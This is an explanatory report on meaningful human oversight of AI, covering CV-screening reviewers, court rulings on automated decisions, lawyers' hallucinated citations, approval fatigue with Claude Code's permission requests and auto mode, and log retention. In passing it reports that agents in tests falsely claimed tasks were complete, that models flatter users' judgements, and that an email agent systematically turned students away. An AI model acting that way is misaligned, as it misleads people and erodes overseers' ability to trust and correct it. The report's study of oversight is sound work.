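A full-time reviewer has about 150 hours a month, so the company would need seven of them. If it appoints one and asks her to review everything, she has

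150 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 10,000 = 54 seconds for each CV.

| One reviewer's instructions | CVs she reads | Time for each | CVs nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every CV | 10,000 | 54 seconds | 0 |
| Spend three minutes on each | 3,000 | 3 minutes | 7,000 |
| Spend six minutes on each | 1,500 | 6 minutes | 8,500 |

The first arrangement looks best in a policy document, because the company can claim that a person reviews every application. But it would break the validator's condition of at least three minutes per CV. The other two leave most applicants without a review, but the company can choose which applicants get one.

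At six minutes per CV, the reviewer could spend 120 hours on 1,200 borderline CVs, 20 hours on a random sample of 200 from the other 8,800, and 10 hours on 100 test CVs in which the company has planted errors. If 10 of the 200 sampled decisions were wrong, the error rate among the 8,800 would probably be between 3 and 9 per cent, or roughly 240 to 790 wrong decisions a month. The company could weigh those errors against the cost of a second reviewer.

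Even this plan is optimistic, since nobody reads CVs attentively for 150 hours a month. At four hours a day, she would have about 84 hours a month and could review 840 CVs. Her time per CV could also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. If applications doubled and the policy still required her to review them all, it would fall from 54 seconds to 27. A safer policy sets a minimum time per CV and holds back rejections when there are too few reviewers.

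### Appointing the reviewers

The recruiter who already uses the tool may face a conflict of roles if she also oversees it. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager has to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. If the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, the first duty is a reason not to correct it. The company could instead appoint a recruiter from another department who has no post to fill. She would know less about freight planning, so she would need to consult an experienced planner about difficult cases.

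Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes reviewers to the system's errors, citing research in which this helped people recognise such errors later. General AI courses had weak results, as described earlier, so a company would probably do better to train reviewers on mistakes its own tool has made than to lecture them on automation bias.

The design of the job also affects how well people do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to research on work design. For example, a stimulating task and some autonomy help people stay attentive, and people who identify with the role are more likely to find their contribution meaningful. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying, or may overturn outputs just to feel needed. The company could have two people each spend half their time on review and half on interviewing,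 and tell them what happened to the applicants whose applications they reopened.

A reviewer under pressure may also hand the work back to a machine. OpenAI relies on contractors to grade its models' answers, and several of them lost their jobs for having AI do the grading, according to a 404 Media report cited in *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026). A recruiter with 54 seconds per CV could likewise paste each one into a chatbot and copy its verdict, and the company's records would still show that a person had reviewed every application.

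### Information and the power to refuse

A reviewer needs more than the output. According to Mondaq, she may also have to see the underlying inputs, the criteria, the system's known limitations and earlier decisions, and a result with an unexplained confidence score may not be enough. In the CV case, much of this is in the vendor's instructions for use, which the HR manager should pass on. The most useful information may be something the tool never had. If the recruiter can phone an applicant and ask about a two-year gap, she has a good chance of catching the tool's mistake.

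The recruiter also needs to be able to act on what she learns. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A "reopen" button is a pseudo-option if the hiring manager has already filled all the interview slots. Reopening applications one at a time also won't stop a faulty update that is rejecting hundreds of people. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, calls for someone to have the power to suspend the whole system. The recruiter should know which manager can suspend the CV tool and how to reach that person in the evening, before the rejections go out.

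Reviewers may see their own role differently when they have no real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The study measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that people without a choice would catch fewer errors. But a company that wants its reviewers to take responsibility has a reason to give them real options.

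Small burdens can also discourage reviewers from overriding an output. Sterz and colleagues expect that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they couldn't explain their objection well. The company could also ask for a one-line reason for a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing isn't always quicker. More serious consequences of overriding, such as a poor appraisal or the loss of a job, are at issue in a lawsuit against the largest US health insurer.

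### nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1 per cent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

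For a single stay estimated at 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, her appraisal would depend on agreeing with the algorithm, even when a patient's condition gave her good reason to disagree. She might have the knowledge and formal authority that Article 26 would require and still lack what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions".

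Patients and their families sued that month. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements, which said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but let the contract claims go ahead. A company that tells customers that a person makes decisions may therefore have to prove it in court, even where no AI law requires a person to make them.

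UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's the same (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

No court has decided who is right, or whether the company judged staff as STAT reported. But the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care. The company also had to disclose how its internal AI review board had overseen the tool, but it did not have to produce the source code.

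The order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise doesn't show that the denials were wrong, or that the algorithm caused them. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

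### Keeping records and testing the review

Mondaq distinguishes a stated control, such as "a person reviews all rejections", from the arrangement that carries it out and the evidence that it was carried out. The logs that Article 26 requires contain only part of this evidence, because they record what the system did. A record with the recruiter's name and the word "approved" adds little. The company should also record what was on her screen, how long she had the CV open, what she decided and why.

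Many organisations summarise such records as an override rate, which isn't enough on its own to judge whether review works. In this invented example, three reviewers each check 1,000 decisions, 50 of which the tool got wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Right decisions overturned | 2 | 20 | 38 |
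| Wrong decisions left | 14 | 50 | 86 |

Reviewer A removes most of the errors, B doesn't change their number, and C performs the same as someone picking 40 CVs at random. A manager who saw only the first row would rate them equally. An override rate of zero is just as ambiguous, because the tool may have been right every time or the reviewer may have approved everything unread. Reviewers can also meet a company's target for the rate without reading more carefully.

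Seeded test cases (planted errors) can tell these reviewers apart. If the recruiter catches 40 of the 100 allotted to her each month, her true rate of correction is probably between 31 and 50 per cent. Test cases are less practical for measuring how often she overturns correct decisions. To show with reasonable confidence that she stays below the break-even rate of 2.1 per cent calculated earlier, the company would need about 140 test CVs with correct decisions, and she would have to leave every one alone. It takes less effort to have a second person re-examine the overrides from her ordinary work, without seeing who made which decision.

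The errors she misses can also suggest which condition is lacking. If she catches wrong dates but misses unfair treatment of carers, she may need better information about the tool. If she catches most errors in the morning and few after lunch, the likely problem is attention. If she tells a colleague that a score looked wrong but leaves it unchanged, the company should look at her powers and incentives.

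Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which CVs are tests. Otherwise, they may feel the tests are a trap and overturn more decisions to protect themselves. If the company used an AI system to rate the reviewers, that could be a high-risk use, in which case Article 26 would require the company to tell them and their representatives beforehand.

### When a decision counts as human in law

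A company also needs to know whether a court would regard its decisions as made by humans, because data protection law places special limits on automated ones. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm may fully automate a decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of such a decision. The 570 overnight rejections in the original CV case therefore very likely fall under Article 22, whatever the recruiter does with the other 30 CVs.

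The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person for appearances. In guidelines they adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. A company in Uber's position therefore needs evidence of who its reviewers are and what they did.

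In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about a firm further up the chain, the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

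If a recruiter almost always follows the tool's score, a court might similarly conclude that the tool made the decision. This isn't certain, because SCHUFA had passed its score to a separate company and the Court gave no figure for "strongly". Frequent agreement is weak evidence of dependence, since a careful reviewer of a very accurate tool would agree with it too. Results from planted errors would help the company much more because they show what the recruiter does when the tool is wrong.

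The UK put the test into statute in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also made it easier for firms to use solely automated decisions, generally allowing them if firms provide safeguards such as the right to human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

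The statute doesn't set a minimum review time or a required rate of correction. The UK data protection regulator was more specific in its 2023 guidance on AI, which predates the Act. It expects reviewers to actively check the system's recommendation instead of routinely applying it, to weigh it against other factors and to have real influence over the result. A recruiter with 54 seconds per CV would struggle to do that for most applicants.

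Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger protection. In its report of 14 September 2026, quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee holds that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. With this addition, the committee's test is close to the one in Sterz and colleagues, which treats causal power as a separate condition.

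The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants duties along the entire AI supply chain, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* objects that current UK law applies mainly when someone deploys a system, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. These are recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

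### When review replaces a label

EU rules describe in some detail what a human reviewer must do in one area, the publication of AI-generated or AI-altered text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deployers to label such text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this exemption.

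The European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking the facts is the minimum. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or letting a second AI system review the text doesn't qualify. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is editorially responsible and how to contact them.

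Suppose the logistics company publishes an AI-written article on the fire risks of transporting batteries. Its safety officer checks every claim and approves the text, and the company accepts responsibility for it, so the article doesn't need a label. The marketing department then has an AI system rewrite the article to shorten it. The exemption lapses because AI has changed the substance after the sign-off, so the company has to add a label or have the safety officer review the new version.

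Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes real human responsibility for accuracy as the condition for avoiding the label. Some companies may be tempted to claim the exemption without meeting it, since a label could put readers off and outsiders can't see whether anyone checked the facts. A dated record of the changes and the sources consulted would help an honest company defend itself. An editor still has a clearer minimum task under the guidelines than a recruiter has under Article 26, even though a wrongful rejection may do more harm than an unlabelled article.

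### Looking beyond the single reviewer

All these rules focus on one person and what she does with an output. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. She draws on research in sociology and organisation studies that treats expertise as something professionals develop through their dealings with others, rather than as a fixed stock of individual knowledge. On this view, a company needs more than the right reviewer and a well-designed screen to secure good oversight.

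Banks first considers relationships among the professionals who use the system. She worries that confident AI outputs will make people less likely to ask a colleague for advice, and then less willing to accept criticism. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted models that did this. A recruiter who asks a chatbot whether she was right to reject an applicant may therefore get more reassurance than a colleague would give her.

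If the company had seven reviewers, they could meet for an hour each week to discuss cases on which they disagreed. This would take about 30 hours a month of their combined time, enough to review 300 CVs. But they might notice that several of them had seen good applicants with career gaps receive low scores, a pattern that one reviewer could easily take for coincidence.

Banks also wants users and developers to work together. Developers need to study how professionals do their jobs, and professionals can help correct the data, monitor the model and connect it to the values of their field. For the CV tool, a monthly call between the reviewers and the vendor's engineers could get the scoring changed, whereas an override changes only one applicant's result. Finally, her account covers relationships with the people affected. An applicant who can talk to a reviewer may quickly provide information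 the tool didn't have.

Banks offers a theory and practical reasons for it, but does not measure how many errors such relationships prevent. These relationships could also make reviewers more alike. The experiments described earlier suggest that people follow wrong advice from colleagues as well as from machines, so a respected senior recruiter might talk the others out of a correct objection. The reviewers should therefore record their own judgements before they discuss a case. The company must also still assign oversight to particular people, because Article 26 requires it and because, in a group where everyone may raise a problem, each member may expect someone else to do it.

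## What end users can check, from professional tools to AI agents

Most people who use AI have no team of reviewers, and how much they can check alone varies widely. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a court case exists. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually can't test the answer. A programmer who gets a hundred permission requests from an AI agent in an afternoon could check any one of them, but probably not all.

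### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers are better placed to check AI output than almost any other users. They know how to look up a case, and US courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its contents. Language models sometimes invent cases with plausible names and quotations, and despite these advantages, lawyers keep citing them in filings.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin tracks court decisions about such filings in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 after lawyers used ChatGPT for research. The database had 116 cases in May 2025, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the US. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. Four date from 2023, 14 from 2024,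 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October.

In most of these decisions, the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Many led to no more than a warning. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count could rise even if the typical lawyer were becoming more careful.

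Still, hundreds of lawyers skipped this check, possibly because the few minutes it takes for each citation add up. Suppose a brief cites 60 cases and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs five minutes to look up each one. The check would take five hours, worth $1,500. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, skipping the check would save money on average as long as the chance of a fine was below one in two. Lawyers also risk suspension and losing the case, but a lawyer in a hurry may not think of that.

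Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn notes that lawyers have kept citing AI-invented cases despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, she suggests that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get their attention. Opposing lawyers have a growing incentive to look for invented cases, because courts have begun to reimburse them for the work. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations.

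Higher penalties do not work on everyone. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply and his next brief each contained another false citation. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a plaintiff who kept citing invented cases after the court had sanctioned them, even in the brief opposing further sanctions.

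Some lawyers also relied on another check that failed. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but didn't check the citations himself. Others trusted tools made for lawyers, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

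The quick check shows only that a case exists. The *Flycatcher* brief also misattributed quotations, an error lawyers can find only by reading the cases, as US courts expect them to. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that a Brooklyn judge found a breach over a single invented case, though she imposed no sanction.

Software could do the easier part of the job, which is checking that the cited cases exist. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and a court could run something similar on every filing before accepting it. The lawyer would still have to judge whether a real case supports the argument.

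### Consumers and the limits of a warning

People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, more than lawyers do. The federal rule on signed filings applies to them too. They can search for a case by name, but they may not have access to the full text or know whether it supports their argument. Consumers who ask a chatbot about tax or medicine have much the same problem, because they are asking about subjects they don't know.

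Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A customer who learns this can ask for a human or avoid sharing private information, but she still can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not help a user identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives her 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the warning prompts her to check 20 at random. On average she will find two of the errors. If the product instead marked the 20 answers most likely to be wrong, and those included six of the errors, she could find all six with the same effort. Only the provider can build such a feature. The general warning is much cheaper, and it lets the provider say that the customer knew the risk.

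A consumer can check a chatbot's answer by opening the source it cites, comparing the answer with facts she knows about herself, or asking a professional before doing anything she can't undo. These checks work best when she already suspects a problem.

The EU's duty to promote AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly, does little for customers or job applicants. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The Commission then proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training, and lawmakers amended the article in 2026. The debate was about how firmly to bind employers, and neither the original wording nor the Commission's proposal gave customers or job applicants a right to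 training.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

An AI agent presents its user with many small decisions instead of one answer. Reed and colleagues distinguish between choosing the goal, which the user still does, and choosing the means, which the user leaves to the agent. The user can supervise those means in several ways. Suppose the recruiter in the CV case has an agent arrange 30 interviews. The agent might take 300 actions to read calendars, email applicants, book rooms and update records. The times in the table are invented.

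| Arrangement | What the recruiter decides | Her time | What she could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Yes or no, 300 times | 50 minutes, at 10 seconds each | An email to the wrong applicant after 200 harmless requests |
| Approve a plan | Whether the proposed steps make sense | 5 minutes | A sensible step that goes wrong, such as merging the records of two people with the same name |
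| Set limits in advance | What the agent may not do and when it must ask | 20 minutes, plus later changes | A harm that none of her limits covers |
| Watch and interrupt | When to step in | As long as the agent runs | An email that goes out before she has read it |

The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented.

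Like override rates, approval rates alone don't show whether people are paying attention. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and swap one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that auto mode would have allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943.

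Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not the low rate at the start. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and some may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic was also testing its own product and wanted to reduce interruptions. Programmers working on their own projects may catch more dangerous commands, but they would have to catch several times as many to match the automated check.

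Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and the user has to approve actions again after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams.

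The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual commands. It doesn't show that they catch more errors, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else. Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more errors in plans by planting dangerous steps in them.

Many users had moved from approving the agent's actions to interrupting it before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined interactive use of Claude Code and tracked approvals among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns (the work it does in response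 to a message), and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

This could mean experienced users have learned when to step in. But some rise in interruptions would follow from the change in settings alone, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who has switched approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The data don't show how many harmful actions went ahead because nobody interrupted.

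### Deciding before the agent acts

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper from September 2026, Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that people should make the most important choices before an agent starts work. They would keep approvals and interruptions, but only for situations the person has specified in advance. They argue that checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that looking for patterns afterwards can be too late.

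One example is the head of a research group whose agent answers her email, handling dozens of messages an hour. The agent declines meetings for sound reasons, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She might have approved each refusal on its own, but she would object to the overall pattern.

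Under this proposal, the supervisor would first write a "normative agenda" setting out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter (such as her duty to her students) and when it must hand a decision back to her. After each period of work, she would inspect what happened and revise the agenda. Much of the content comes from her job, since a supervisor has duties to students whether or not she writes them down.

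Baum and colleagues ask her to guard against the types of harm her role obliges her to prevent, such as leaks of confidential work. They expect the agenda to be incomplete and don't require her to foresee every harm. If a manuscript leaks in a way nobody could have predicted, she is still "answerable", meaning she owes the people affected an explanation of what she did and why. They don't think she deserves blame if she can justify or excuse her choices. If the agent ignored a sound agenda because of its design, the provider must answer as well.

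This answer works reasonably well for moral responsibility, because she chose to delegate and had a chance to take precautions. It is less satisfactory as protection, because revising the agenda after a leak helps the next author but doesn't make the first manuscript confidential again. For harms that can't be undone, the limits have to be set before the agent acts, for example with a rule that it never forwards unpublished work without asking. The agenda can also include an instruction to stop when a case is unfamiliar, but this only helps if the agent recognises that it is.

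Inspection also requires some foresight. Suppose the agent handles 1,600 messages a week and wrongly turns away ten students. If she reads 50 messages at random, she has a 73 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten. A count of refusals by type of sender would reveal the problem immediately, but she would have to think to ask for it. If she doesn't, her best chance of finding out is to hear from the students, provided they know whom to tell.

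*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's supervisor may also lack the records, seeing only the final output while another firm controls the logs. The agent's own summary can't replace those logs, because agents in tests cited by Baum and colleagues reported that a task was complete when it was not.

There is some discouraging evidence about what users do when they can set limits themselves. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Five per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. Presumably they were mostly trying to avoid interruptions, rather than writing an agenda of the kind Baum and colleagues describe. But a busy person who has to define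 boundaries may well draw them so widely that they exclude almost nothing.

Baum and colleagues accept that their approach takes time and attention, and that documented agendas could create an illusion of control. They also doubt that current agents meet the approach's technical requirements. They conclude that organisations should postpone deployment if a high-risk use needs this kind of oversight and the requirements can't be met. This is demanding, but it avoids pretending that people can exercise control that the system doesn't allow.

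When a consumer uses a shopping agent, the provider will have made most of the choices in advance. She has no professional role to guide her and is unlikely to set more than a spending limit. Baum and colleagues account for this by allowing providers to supply default agendas and safeguards.

### What users learn and who takes the blame

Even a good agenda corrects only one person's agent. If the refusals came from a general tendency to put short-notice requests last, the developer would need to hear about it. In *The Supply Chain is a Circle* (2026), the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argues that AI governance focuses on the firms that develop systems and overlooks what happens when people use them. On this view, users' experience should travel back along the supply chain to developers.

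Anthropic's new default is an example of this, because the company changed the product in response to users' behaviour. But users' clicks alone couldn't show how many dangerous commands they were missing. Developers also need to hear about harms, which many users notice only later or not at all.

When an AI tool invents a citation, the court may punish the lawyer, but the tool's maker may never learn of the error. For 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Courts could help by asking each time which tool and version the lawyer used, and sending the answer to the maker.

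Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must correct faults and collect data on how those systems perform. But the deployer's duty to report problems to providers doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. They need an easy way to report problems and a provider willing to investigate.

Asking more of users risks blaming them for faults they couldn't have found. Tschider (2024) argues that a human in the loop cannot overcome poor design. This concern applies least to the lawyers, who could have looked up the cases and had a professional duty to do so, and much more to consumers, who may have had only a warning to go on.

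In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. But the court also entered a default judgment against his client, which lost the case without a decision on its merits. The client had presumably hired a lawyer because it couldn't check the law itself.

Users of agents fall somewhere between lawyers and consumers. A programmer who switches off every safeguard on a live database has made a real choice. Approving a dangerous command as the 60th request of the day is also a mistake, but the developer decided how many requests the programmer would see and how clearly each would show the danger. Once the developer knows that people miss most dangerous commands, it can't reasonably treat a click on "approve" as proof that someone has checked the command.

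## How a decision is traced and challenged afterwards

Suppose the freight planner whom the CV tool ranked 41st writes to the logistics company in July to ask why it rejected her in March. To answer her, the company has to find out what happened to her CV on one night in March. A log entry that reads "score 74, rejected" confirms the result, but it doesn't show why the tool gave her a 74 or whether anyone had a chance to notice the mistake.

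### Reconstructing one decision

| Record | What it would settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The CV as the tool received it | Whether the tool read the line explaining the gap | Vendor, and the company if it kept the file |
| Model version | Whether the model has changed since March | Model firm, and the vendor if it noted the version |
| System prompt and scoring code in use that night | Whether the prompt already favoured "steady progression" | Vendor |
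| Score and rank | How close she came to the shortlist | Vendor and company |
| Cut-off, and who set it | Whether another setting would have let her through | Company |
| What the recruiter opened, for how long, and what she did | Whether a person considered the application | Vendor, if its engineers chose to log this |
| Time of the rejection email | Whether anyone could still have stopped it | Whoever runs the email system |

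The recruiter never opened this CV, so the record of her actions should be empty. An empty record would be good evidence that the tool decided alone, but only if the software records when a recruiter opens a file.

Many companies couldn't fill in the table. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov, points out that firms often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. If the model firm has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to tell which set-up rejected the planner.

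Even with complete records, the company would have to run the CV again, with and without the gap, to find out whether the gap mattered. It can do this only if the March model still exists, and one run of each version is not enough. Suppose the same CV's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the planner's CV scores 74 with the gap and 83 without it, the 9-point difference could easily be chance, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (4 × √2). With 20 runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.3 points, so a 9-point difference would be clear.

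AI agents leave much more to reconstruct. Jenkins and colleagues want the records to show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence they had and when they could have intervened. A list of the 300 actions the recruiter's agent took to arrange interviews would not show any of this by itself.

### What the AI Act makes firms keep

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates in use. They don't have to help explain a result to the person it affected. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum the logs must contain, including who verified each match. It has no such list for hiring tools, so a vendor could comply without recording anything the recruiter did.

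Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, the same minimum as for deployers. The vendor has to keep its technical documentation for ten years. An investigator who arrives after three years could therefore read how the vendor designed the tool, but might find no record of the planner's application.

Six months may be too short even if she complains promptly. If the company rejected her on 1 March, it could delete the logs as early as 1 September. If she writes on 20 July, the GDPR gives the company one month to reply, or three if the request is complex, so the deadline could be 20 October. A company that wanted to answer properly would preserve her records when her letter arrived and ask the vendor to do the same.

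The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lets the AI Office order firms to preserve data it needs for an investigation. But the AI Office supervises only some systems, chiefly those whose model and application come from the same corporate group and those built into very large online platforms. The CV vendor uses another firm's model, so a national authority would supervise its tool.

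Keeping everything for longer would help applicants who complain late, but it would also expose thousands of CVs, with details of illnesses and family circumstances, to misuse. Jenkins and colleagues suggest separating routine data from the evidence a regulator would need, and limiting who can open each. For the CV tool, that could mean keeping scores, versions and settings for several years but deleting most CVs after a few months. The company could then show how the tool was set up in March, though it would need the applicant to send her CV again.

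Lawmakers postponed duties for hiring tools, including automatic logging, to December 2027, according to *AI Act update* (2026), a guide from Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL. Until then, how much evidence survives depends mainly on contracts, data protection law and engineers' habits.

The company that must explain the decision also depends on others for much of this evidence. If the vendor is the company's processor under data protection law, it must help the company answer requests like hers as far as possible. But the vendor can't hand over a prompt it has overwritten, and the model firm may have agreed only to its own standard terms.

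### Finding out that software made the decision

The planner first has to suspect that software rejected her. The GDPR already requires the company to tell applicants about significant decisions made solely by automated means, usually in a privacy notice that few people read. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will also require the company to tell them when a high-risk system only assists with a decision. The disclosure rules in Article 50 already apply, but they don't help an applicant when a tool scores her CV in the background.

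### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. That decision was final, but she had to go to another court to enforce it, and that court asked the EU Court what the agency had to do in practice.

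The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

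A good answer to the planner might be that the tool counted two years without a job against her, and that she would have scored 83 without the gap. She would learn almost nothing from a sentence about "ranking candidates on overall suitability". But the company could also truthfully reply that a degree in logistics would have raised her score to 82. That answer is less embarrassing for the company because it would not lead her to suspect a bias against carers, so she should ask about the gap specifically.

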